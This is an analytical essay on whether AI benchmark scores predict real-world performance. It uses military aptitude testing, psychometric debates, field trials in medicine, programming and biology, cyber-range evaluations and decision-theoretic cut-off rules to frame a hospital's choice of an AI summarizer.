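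These results can both hold because the two tests set different standards. With 96 entries, a second factor has to be fairly large to stand out from random data, while a small gain in prediction can be detected. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence that work benchmarks are special. It suggests that models differ in more than one way and that a single average loses some of that information. Zhu used another benchmark as the criterion throughout, so the study leaves open whether any of these scores predict professional work.

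Desai and colleagues asked instead whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. They excluded 8 of their 56 benchmarks from the main analysis because the models hardly differed on them or formatting problems distorted the scores. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. But safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For example, benchmarks labeled "refusal," which check whether a model turns down harmful requests, sometimes had correlations near or below zero with one another.

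Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format had about twice the weight of sharing a subject in predicting how closely two benchmarks would agree (.275 compared with .138). Benchmarks on which a language model graded free-form answers were especially similar to one another. The ASVAB likewise predicted written tests better than hands-on tests, partly because it was a written test itself. A benchmark can therefore predict another benchmark very well for reasons, such as a shared format, that would not apply to work on a hospital ward.

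They also predicted individual answers, using a statistical model from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, first giving each AI model one ability for a pair of benchmarks and then a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities hardly improved the predictions for pairs with the same capability label, and improved them somewhat more for pairs with the same safety label. Predicting individual answers is closer to predicting which tasks an AI model will succeed on, but the tasks here are still benchmark questions.

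### The contest with 149 teams

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking AI agents by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between agents' ranks on a leaderboard's tasks and their ranks on unseen tasks. The unseen tasks could be similar to the old ones, involve different equipment, or be reworded versions of the same requests. This meaning is narrower than the one military psychologists use, because the criterion is still performance on a test.

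A correlation also describes a whole group of systems, so it can't rank them individually. The proposal therefore gives each system a score, which is its average result minus one penalty if its rank changes a lot between sets of unseen tasks and another if its results vary a lot from task to task. The size of the penalties is undecided, so nobody knows yet whether the score would predict better than the plain average.

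The most striking evidence in its favor comes from *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), which reports a correlation of −.13 between public and hidden rankings in a contest that 149 teams entered. The teams built agents for industrial maintenance, with one track for planning the work and another for carrying it out.

Although 149 teams registered, the correlation of −.13 in the execution track is based on the 13 teams with usable results. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.64 to .45. In the planning track, with 20 teams, the correlation was .69, but average scores fell from 54 on the public tasks to 43 on the hidden ones. Every team had to use the same Llama language model, so the contest compared the software teams built around it and can't show whether benchmarks rank models correctly.

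The tests were also short, with 11 public and 11 hidden scenarios. The public leader in the execution track went from 8 successes to 5, and two other teams went from 5 to 7. If an average team succeeds about 55 percent of the time, its score on 11 scenarios has a standard error of 15 percentage points from chance alone. Even if the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and didn't change between the public and hidden scenarios, the two sets of scores would correlate only about .3.

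*Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats correlations below .85 as support for its view that rankings don't transfer, and cites the correlation of −.13 as partial support. Under the same assumptions, each set would need about 140 scenarios before perfectly stable teams could reach .85. The contest is good evidence that 11 scenarios are too few to rank similar systems, but weak evidence that rankings fail to carry over to new equipment.

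Rankings can carry over very well when the systems are more varied and the scores more reliable. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), 24 entries ranked in nearly the same order on public and held-out tasks, which works out to about 94 percent of pairs ranked the same way. The held-out tasks came from the same benchmark, so this mainly shows that the benchmark is reliable. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* has no field data either, and acknowledges that it can't yet connect its rankings to outcomes such as how often operators override an agent or how many incidents the agent prevents.

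### The dispute over human testing methods

The concepts of factors, abilities and question difficulty come from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits in people. Researchers disagree about whether these concepts mean anything when the test taker is a language model.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends a version of the psychometric approach based on nomological networks, which are maps of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to particular tasks. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with success at logic puzzles and at continuing number sequences, and should be related to working memory. Researchers would draw the map first, then build benchmarks and check whether the scores fit it.

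Freiesleben prefers this network approach to two alternatives. The first holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. That is hard to establish for a language model, because research on the inner workings of models has mostly explained narrow behaviors such as addition. The second requires only that the evidence justify a particular use of the scores, which Freiesleben thinks gives researchers too little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Networks may even be easier to build for models than for people, since a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired.

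Sühr and colleagues object to taking tests designed for people and reading the results as human traits. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm: the monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their technical argument concerns measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to. In a simple version,

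score on a question = α + λ × trait + noise

where λ is how strongly the question reflects the trait and α is the expected score when the trait is zero. If α or λ differs between people and models, the same score doesn't indicate the same level of the trait.

Personality tests usually include reversed questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that agrees with everything therefore scores near the middle, as the average person does. Researchers could easily conclude that the model has a normal personality when it only tends to agree with whatever statement it is given.

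A medical licensing exam has a similar weakness. Nearly everyone who passes has also spent years in medical training and seen real patients, so a person's pass is evidence of many skills the exam doesn't test. A model can pass without that training or experience, so a hospital can't assume that a model with a doctor's score has a doctor's other skills, even if the questions are excellent and none of them leaked.

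Sühr and colleagues also see a problem with relying on correlations between benchmarks. If a new intelligence benchmark correlates with the old ones, they may all measure intelligence or just how much computing power went into training. It is also unclear what population a sample of models should represent, or whether a model counts as one test taker or many. Sühr and colleagues still want researchers to use psychometric methods to build tests for AI, and they accept that benchmarks can be useful for ranking models. Researchers can also run experiments on models that they could never run on people, such as giving two models the same extra training before a test.

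The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks from the titles. Both want scores to fit into a tested network of relationships, but they differ on whether to start from theories of the human mind. Freiesleben would start from a well-supported theory of human abilities, partly because readers will take a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, but concedes that the network may turn out differently for models. Kearns thinks imported theories will distort the results and would build the network from the models' own scores, including model size from the start. Kearns seems to have the better case, because model size and release date explain so much of the variation among models and have no real counterpart in theories of human ability.

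The hospital can use a benchmark without settling this. The wartime test of general information predicted success in pilot training without measuring flying ability, and a benchmark could likewise predict omitted allergies without measuring a recognized psychological trait. But if nobody understands why the link holds, it is risky to assume that it will hold for new kinds of models. If developers change how they train models, scores may rise for reasons unrelated to summaries, and the hospital would have to measure the link again.

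## What field trials of AI systems have found

The hospital can give the summarizer to some of its nurses and see whether handovers improve, instead of forecasting errors from a benchmark score. That would be a field trial, a study of a system used by its real users on real work, with a comparison group where possible.

A benchmark score describes an AI system alone, while a field trial measures how much the system changes the results people get. If an AI summarizer omits 1 percent of important facts and nurses' own notes also omit 1 percent, the summarizer could have an excellent score and still make no difference to how complete the notes are.

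Most trials test only one or a few systems, far too few to estimate a benchmark's validity coefficient. But a trial of a high-scoring system still shows whether it also performs well in the field, and a detailed trial may show what hindered it.

### How a field trial works

Suppose the hospital wants to compare AI summaries with its usual handover notes. If wards volunteered for the AI, the keenest and best-staffed might come forward, and their handovers would probably be better even without it. So a computer should choose at random which kind of note the nurses on each ward get each night. With enough nights, the two groups will be similar in staffing, patients and everything else, including things nobody measured.

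The hospital also has to choose its main outcome before it sees any results, and ideally publish that choice in advance (preregistration). If it measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the system affected none of them, there would still be a 64 percent chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Each night should be analyzed in the group it was randomly assigned to, even though some nurses may give up on the AI summaries after an hour and go back to the full record. Leaving out those nights would make the system look better, because they are probably the nights when it worked worst.

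Few published trials meet all these conditions. Some use real users but invented cases, and hardly any can hide from users whether they have an AI.

### Chatbots and members of the public

The hospital's vendor offered a score on medical licensing questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared scores of this kind with what happened when ordinary people used the same models. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

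Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group provided 600 responses.

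The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than the people using models, which still works out to fewer than half of its answers.

The conversations show where the information got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a user |
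|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss, of about 26 percentage points on average, came from the conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

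The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users included it in their final answer only about half of those times. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7 percent were right, so users were barely able to pick out the good suggestions.

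The 60-point gap probably exaggerates the problem, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model working alone may have listed more, giving it more chances to match. The gap was smaller on the other question, about what to do, which allowed only one answer. The models scored 56.3 percent alone, and users scored under 44.2 percent. Users did about the same as the control group, so the chatbots gave them no detectable help in deciding whether to see a doctor.

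Bean and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted this. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared models' scores on them with users' scores in the trial. The models scored higher at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and at choosing what to do in 26 of the 30. In several combinations, the model scored above 80 percent on the benchmark while users scored below 20 percent in the trial. Benchmark scores and users' scores were largely uncorrelated.

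This last result is weaker than it seems. It concerns which scenarios a model handles well, and with only three models tested, it provides little evidence about which model to choose. The benchmark scores were also noisy. One scenario had only 6 matching questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent would have a standard error of 16 points on it. That noise may help explain the low correlation, but it doesn't explain the large difference in level.

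Researchers can also have a language model play the patient instead of recruiting people. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and the scenarios that were hard for them were not the ones that were hard for real people. Their responses also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

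The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than people worried about their own symptoms. On the other hand, real patients are frightened and don't have a written description in front of them.

The problem remains even when users know much more than the public, as nurses do. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. In a newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions, which the invitation didn't mention. The physicians became more accurate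 overall but relied on the model when they shouldn't have. A nurse with two minutes to read a summary could easily make the same mistake.

### Mammography in Sweden

The most encouraging large trial tested a very different kind of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones.

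Radiologists found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes earlier results from the same trial, which showed a 44 percent reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are diagnosed before the next screening is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is 12 percent lower with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher. They could, but they can't yet say that AI support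 prevents interval cancers.

Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, while interval cancers occurred at rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. Screening therefore found 80.5 percent of the cancers with AI support, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), and about 74 percent without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the share with AI support would still have been 78.4 percent, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the interval cancer rate is the better criterion. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

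We can compare this result with a forecast from an earlier laboratory test. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later had interval cancers. For 83 of them, or 19.3 percent, the system gave its highest risk score and marked the right place, and radiologists looking back could see at least slight signs of the cancer. The system gives that score to about 10 percent of all examinations, far more than a screening program would call back. At stricter thresholds, flagging 4 percent and 1 percent of examinations, the potential reduction in interval cancers was 11.2 and 4.7 percent.

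The trial's 12 percent falls inside this range, but the agreement is only rough because the trial's interval is wide and the software differed slightly. The laboratory test used version 1.5.0 of Transpara, a commercial product, while the trial used version 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Lång and colleagues had warned that their figure was theoretical, since a radiologist may see a correct mark and still not call the woman back.

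Even so, the laboratory result was a much better guide here than licensing questions were for chatbots. The laboratory test and the trial used the same kind of image, from the same country's screening program, and counted the same outcome. The users were specialists in reading mammograms, and they didn't have to describe anything to the software or interpret a long reply. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI flags things in images. It treats diagnosis from unstructured information, which is closer to what chatbots do, as a separate kind of task.

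### The Epic sepsis model

A narrow task doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Epic, whose software holds patients' records in many US hospitals, offered a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a check by people other than the developer on patients whose data wasn't used to build the model. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays.

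The Michigan researchers mainly measured how often Epic's model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random guessing would give .50. Epic had reported .76 to .83, but the researchers found .63. In 100 hospital stays, the model would have raised an alert in about 18. About 7 patients would have had sepsis, and the alerts would have covered only 2 or 3 of them.

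The criterion seems to explain much of the difference. When the researchers also counted the model's scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the result rose from .63 to .80. By then doctors may already have ordered tests or antibiotics, and the model's scores could reflect those orders, so its warnings could look accurate without helping doctors.

In 2022, Epic revised how the model defined the start of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The .63 result therefore applies to the old version, and a hospital using the new one would need new evidence. The study also measured only predictions, so even a good result would not have shown whether the alerts helped patients.

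### Experienced programmers

Laboratory experiments on AI coding tools had found large benefits. In one, programmers with an AI assistant finished writing a small web server 56 percent faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that this task is unusual and that the models had probably seen many similar examples in training.

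Earlier field studies often counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, by making code longer or splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues at METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks first. Sixteen developers listed real issues in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each issue would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI for each issue. They measured how long the developer took to finish it, including changes after review.

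The developers expected AI to cut their time on the 246 tasks by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

A hospital that relied on a staff survey could make the same mistake. But the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so the effect may have been very small. The developers also reported their own times.

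Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The developers already knew their projects extremely well, so an AI had less to add. The projects also had high standards, so code that worked still needed more effort before anyone would merge it. METR's later study of maintainers found the same problem with code that passes benchmark tests. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor, the code editor that was the main AI tool, before the study. The AI models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

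### When people won't work without AI

METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools from August 2025. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Study | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

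The returning developers were slower with AI at first and later appeared to be faster. But both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

The study ran into problems because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among participants, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to join.

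Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving across all 100 is 25 percent. If the developer holds back 20 of the tasks that AI would speed up, the average saving among the remaining 80 is 19 percent. Holding back 40 would reduce it to 8 percent. Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

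This resembles the military services' problem with rejected recruits, except that the programmers did the selecting themselves, and METR could not realistically require them to work without their AI tools.

The study had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

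It is unclear how much larger the true speedup is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data, giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers likely to be missing. The estimates ranged from a 5 percent to a 25 percent speedup, compared with 6 percent overall. The values used were deliberately chosen to favor large speedups, so 25 percent is not a best guess.

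Time per task also leaves out the effect on the rest of the team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI programming, describes data collected automatically from the tools of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The teams had no randomly chosen comparison group, so other changes at the companies may be partly responsible. Still, a hospital should check whether faster summaries make more work for the pharmacists and doctors who have to correct them.

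### Novices in a biology laboratory

Frontier models score better than experts on several biology benchmarks, which has raised concern that the models could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from three companies. Participants worked alone on laboratory tasks for up to eight weeks. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, and the people judging success didn't know who had used AI. Anyone who dropped out counted as not having finished.

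In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. With so few successes, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times as high. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

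The trial found less benefit from AI than the benchmark scores would have led people to expect, most likely because the benchmarks covered written knowledge and short tasks on a computer, while the trial required weeks of practical work. The trial is not good evidence that AI gives no help, and the models it tested date from mid-2025.

### A simulated network and real attacks

Nobody can run a randomized field trial of cyberattacks, so researchers have to compare realistic laboratory tests with reports of actual incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported that both OpenAI models had broken into a well-protected range in every completed run, without human help. The range had no deliberately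 planted way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

This is far more like real work than a set of security questions. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the models had to do original research to get through. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into its outer machines.

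Other conditions make it hard to apply the result to a particular company. The network was small and had no real users or forgotten old equipment. Careless users and old equipment would probably make a real network easier to attack. The test network also ran entirely on the organization's own machines, while most organizations rely partly on cloud services, whose security might make an attack harder. AISI also thought that a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the model's results.

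In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The tools worked faster and more thoroughly than people, but they were noisy and easy to detect. The agency said standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

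The two accounts are compatible because they describe different models and different targets. AISI tested the newest OpenAI models, without safeguards, on a hardened network. Criminals mostly use cheap tools and look for organizations that left something unsecured, so they have little need for original research. Tests on the range show what is possible, much like a hands-on test with an examiner watching, while incident reports show what attackers typically do.

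Incident reports are also a deficient criterion because they include only attacks that someone noticed. An AI that broke in quietly would be missing from them, which may partly explain why the known attacks are noisy.

The reports may also lag behind what attackers can do. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November officials could point to a surge in newly discovered software weaknesses, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in their use by attackers. When AISI published its range result on December 1, the agency responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), without waiting for the same thing to happen to a real company. That seems reasonable for a threat of this kind.

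### Do old trials understate current models?

AI developers often reply to a disappointing trial that the models in it are out of date. They are usually right about the dates.

| Trial | When people last used the system | Published | Age of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues (mammography) | December 2022 | January 2026 | 4 years |
| Bean and colleagues (chatbots) | October 2024 | February 2026 | 26 months |
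| Becker and colleagues (programming) | June 2025 | July 2025 | 18 months |
| Hong and colleagues (biology) | August 2025 | February 2026 | 16 months |

Some of the delay is unavoidable. After screening, the Swedish researchers had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. A recruit's aptitude changes little in that time, but developers can release several generations of a model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Eight months later, two models finished the hardest range on every attempt.

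Whether a newer model would close a gap depends on what caused it. The chatbots in the medical trial named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add very little. A newer model might still help a lot if it asked about symptoms the user forgot to mention, or gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would do better.

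The reply is stronger for programming. The slowdown of early 2025 was partly due to the tools' limitations, and METR believes that developers were getting more from AI by early 2026. People had also become more used to the tools, which may explain some of the improvement. Better instructions could help beginners in a laboratory, but the beginners would still have to do the work by hand.

An old trial can also overstate the benefit of a current system. The control group in the medical trial mostly used search engines and trusted websites. If search engines now answer health questions with AI, people without a chatbot may do better than they did in 2024, so a chatbot would help less. Users may also become less careful as models get more accurate, and miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

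Evidence from the second half of 2026 fills only part of the gap. The physicians' study of skin conditions deals with users directly, but the data on programming teams and the reports of cyberattacks have no randomized comparison group. AISI's result is the most recent, but it comes from a laboratory test.

Researchers can sometimes repeat part of an old trial without recruiting new participants. The medical researchers have the messages people wrote to the chatbots, including those that left out important symptoms. Someone could send the same opening messages to a current model and have doctors check whether it asks for what is missing. That would show whether the first of the two losses, the one caused by incomplete messages, has shrunk. Researchers would need new participants to find out whether people now follow good advice when they get it.

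## Turning validity evidence into a deployment decision

Suppose the hospital has established that a benchmark correlates .38 with good work on the ward. It can't decide whether to buy a high-scoring system from that figure alone. In *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation*, a study of US Navy technical schools, Curtis (1967) pointed out that a validity coefficient leaves out the base rate, the selection ratio, and how serious each kind of mistake is. The base rate is the share of candidates who would succeed if chosen at random, and the selection ratio is the share of candidates accepted.

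### From a correlation to a success rate

In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables that give the share of accepted candidates who will succeed, based on the validity coefficient, the share of candidates accepted, and the share who would succeed if the test were not used. The National Research Council's example of 400 people covers one invented group, while the tables cover a wide range of cases. The tables assume that test scores and performance follow a joint bell curve, and they count performance as either satisfactory or not.

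The general formula, set out in *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, divides the share of candidates who both pass the test and succeed by the share who pass the test. If half of all candidates would do the job well and the employer takes the top half on the test, it reduces to

success rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the validity coefficient and the angle is in radians. For a validity of .38, the arcsine is .390, and dividing by π gives .124, so 62.4 percent of those accepted will succeed.

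| Validity | Success rate among those accepted | Failures accepted, per 1,000 candidates | Good candidates rejected, per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 250 | 250 |
| .26 | 58% | 208 | 208 |
| .38 | 62% | 188 | 188 |
| .50 | 67% | 167 | 167 |

The AFQT's median validity in the JPM Project was .26 before correction for range restriction and .38 after. The corrected figure applies here because the tables use the validity among all applicants. At .38, the test prevents 62 failures among every 500 people accepted, which makes it well worth using if it is cheap.

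The same test improves hiring more when the employer is more selective. With a validity of .40 and a base rate of 50 percent, 82 percent of hires succeed if the employer takes only the top 5 percent of applicants, compared with 52 percent if it takes the top 95 percent.

The base rate can matter even more. In Curtis's data, the selection tests had a validity of .68 for machinist's mates and slightly above .60 for electronics technicians. But 90 percent of recruits would have graduated as machinist's mates without the tests, so the tests could raise the graduation rate by at most 10 percentage points. They raised it to 99 percent. For electronics technicians, the rate rose from an estimated 56 percent to 90 percent. The Navy was also more selective for that school, which explains part of the difference.

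A hospital therefore needs a rough idea of what share of the systems on the market are good enough. If nine in ten are, even an excellent benchmark can add little. If one in ten is, a system that scores in the top half on a benchmark with a validity of .40 still has only a 16 percent chance of being good enough.

### Setting a cut-off score

A cut-off score is the minimum for acceptance. Curtis derived a rule for where to put it. Accept a candidate if

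chance of success / chance of failure > loss from accepting a failure / loss from rejecting a success

If the two losses are equal, the cut-off should be where a candidate has an even chance of succeeding, which also produces the fewest mistakes. Held and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for the military, because the two losses are never equal and their relative size changes with the recruiting market.

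Curtis also used the rule in reverse. If the Navy's existing cut-offs were ideal, the estimated chance of graduating at each one implies how bad the Navy thought it was to accept someone who fails.

| School | Graduated, among those above the cut-off | Estimated chance of graduating at the cut-off | Implied cost of accepting a failure (rejecting a graduate = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics technician | 90% | 62% | 1.6 |
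| Sonarman | 91% | 96% | 24 |
| Machinist's mate | 99% | 97% | 32 |
| Yeoman (clerical work) | 98% | 99% | 99 |

It's hard to believe that a clerk who failed cost the Navy 99 times as much as turning away one who would have passed, and Curtis thought the results made the cut-offs suspect. The estimates are also shaky, because people right at the cut-off should do worse than those above it, yet the 96 percent estimate for sonar is higher than the graduation rate for everyone above the cut-off. Still, the calculation is useful because it reveals an organization's implicit judgment about costs.

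Suppose the hospital thinks buying an unsafe summarizer would be 20 times as bad as passing up a safe one. It should then buy only if the chance that the system is safe exceeds 20/21, or about 95 percent. If half of all systems are safe and the benchmark's validity is .38, even a system that scores in the top 5 percent has only about an 80 percent chance of being safe. The benchmark can help the hospital make a shortlist, but the hospital will need other evidence before it buys.

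The Navy's nuclear program shows how to judge a change in a cut-off. Held and colleagues estimate that 89 percent of trainees succeed if the program accepts only the top 5 percent of young people, and 79 percent if it accepts the top 10 percent. Out of 1,000 young people, the lower cut-off adds 50 trainees, of whom about 34 succeed and 16 fail, a success rate of only about 69 percent. Lowering the cut-off makes sense if admitting a trainee who fails is less than about twice as bad as rejecting one who would have graduated.

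The choice of criterion can change a cut-off substantially. Held and colleagues cite a Marine Corps study in which the score needed to keep failures to no more than 10 percent was 81 when failure was defined by a job knowledge test, and 29 when it was defined by supervisors' ratings.

A single cut-off on a total score can also hide a dangerous weakness. During the Second World War, the Navy chose operators of submarine listening gear by their combined scores for hearing and mechanical comprehension. Some college-trained men qualified because of their mechanical scores, then failed because they couldn't tell sounds apart. The Navy replaced the combined score with a separate minimum for each ability.

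But too many separate minimums can exclude people almost at random. By 1997 the nuclear program had six ASVAB requirements, and a recruit who missed any of them by one point was rejected. Most recruits met most of the requirements, but only 26 percent met them all. The tests overlapped heavily, so much of this exclusion came from measurement error. A hospital should set a separate limit for omitted allergies but be wary of setting ten limits. If a good system has an independent 95 percent chance of passing each one, it will fail at least one 40 percent of the time.

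### Why the military counts the cost

High scorers cost more to recruit as the services look for more of them, and a high cut-off turns away people who want to serve.

The National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994) describes a model that finds the cheapest mix of recruits for a given level of performance. It predicts each recruit's hands-on test score for every year of a four-year term and multiplies each score by the chance that the recruit is still serving that year. A recruit who scores 75 every year contributes 300 over the full term, or 150 if they leave after two years. The model also adds up the costs of recruiting, training and pay. For the Army's 1990 intake, it found a mix with the same expected performance and fewer high-quality recruits (59 percent instead of 62) that cost $6.61 billion instead of $6.70 billion.

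Experts have to set the performance goal because the model can't be used to determine how much performance is enough. The model works with expected values, so the mix it produces will fall short of the goal about half the time. The shortfall will usually be small when there are tens of thousands of recruits whose results vary independently.

The military also has to relax its standards when recruits are scarce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in November 2026, at least 60 percent of each service's new recruits are supposed to score above average on the AFQT. By law, no more than 4 percent may come from Category IV, though the Secretary can raise this limit to 20 percent after notifying Congress. In fiscal year 2026 the Army met its target of 61,500 recruits, but only 58.2 percent scored above average, the second year in a row it missed the standard.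 A hospital rarely faces this pressure, because it can keep writing handover notes as it does now if no system is good enough.

### When one choice goes to every site

Suppose half of all applicants would do a job well, and a service takes 1,000 recruits who scored in the top half on a test with a validity of .38. About 624 of them will succeed. If their outcomes are independent, chance will rarely change that number by more than about 30, so the service can use it for planning.

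Suppose a chain of 1,000 clinics uses a benchmark with the same validity to choose one summarizer from the top half. If the system performs about the same everywhere, there is a 62 percent chance that it works well at all 1,000 clinics and a 38 percent chance that it works badly at all of them. The expected number of successful clinics is still 624, but the actual number will be close to either 0 or 1,000. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 62 percent makes the test worth using on recruits, but the chain's single system could still fail at every clinic.

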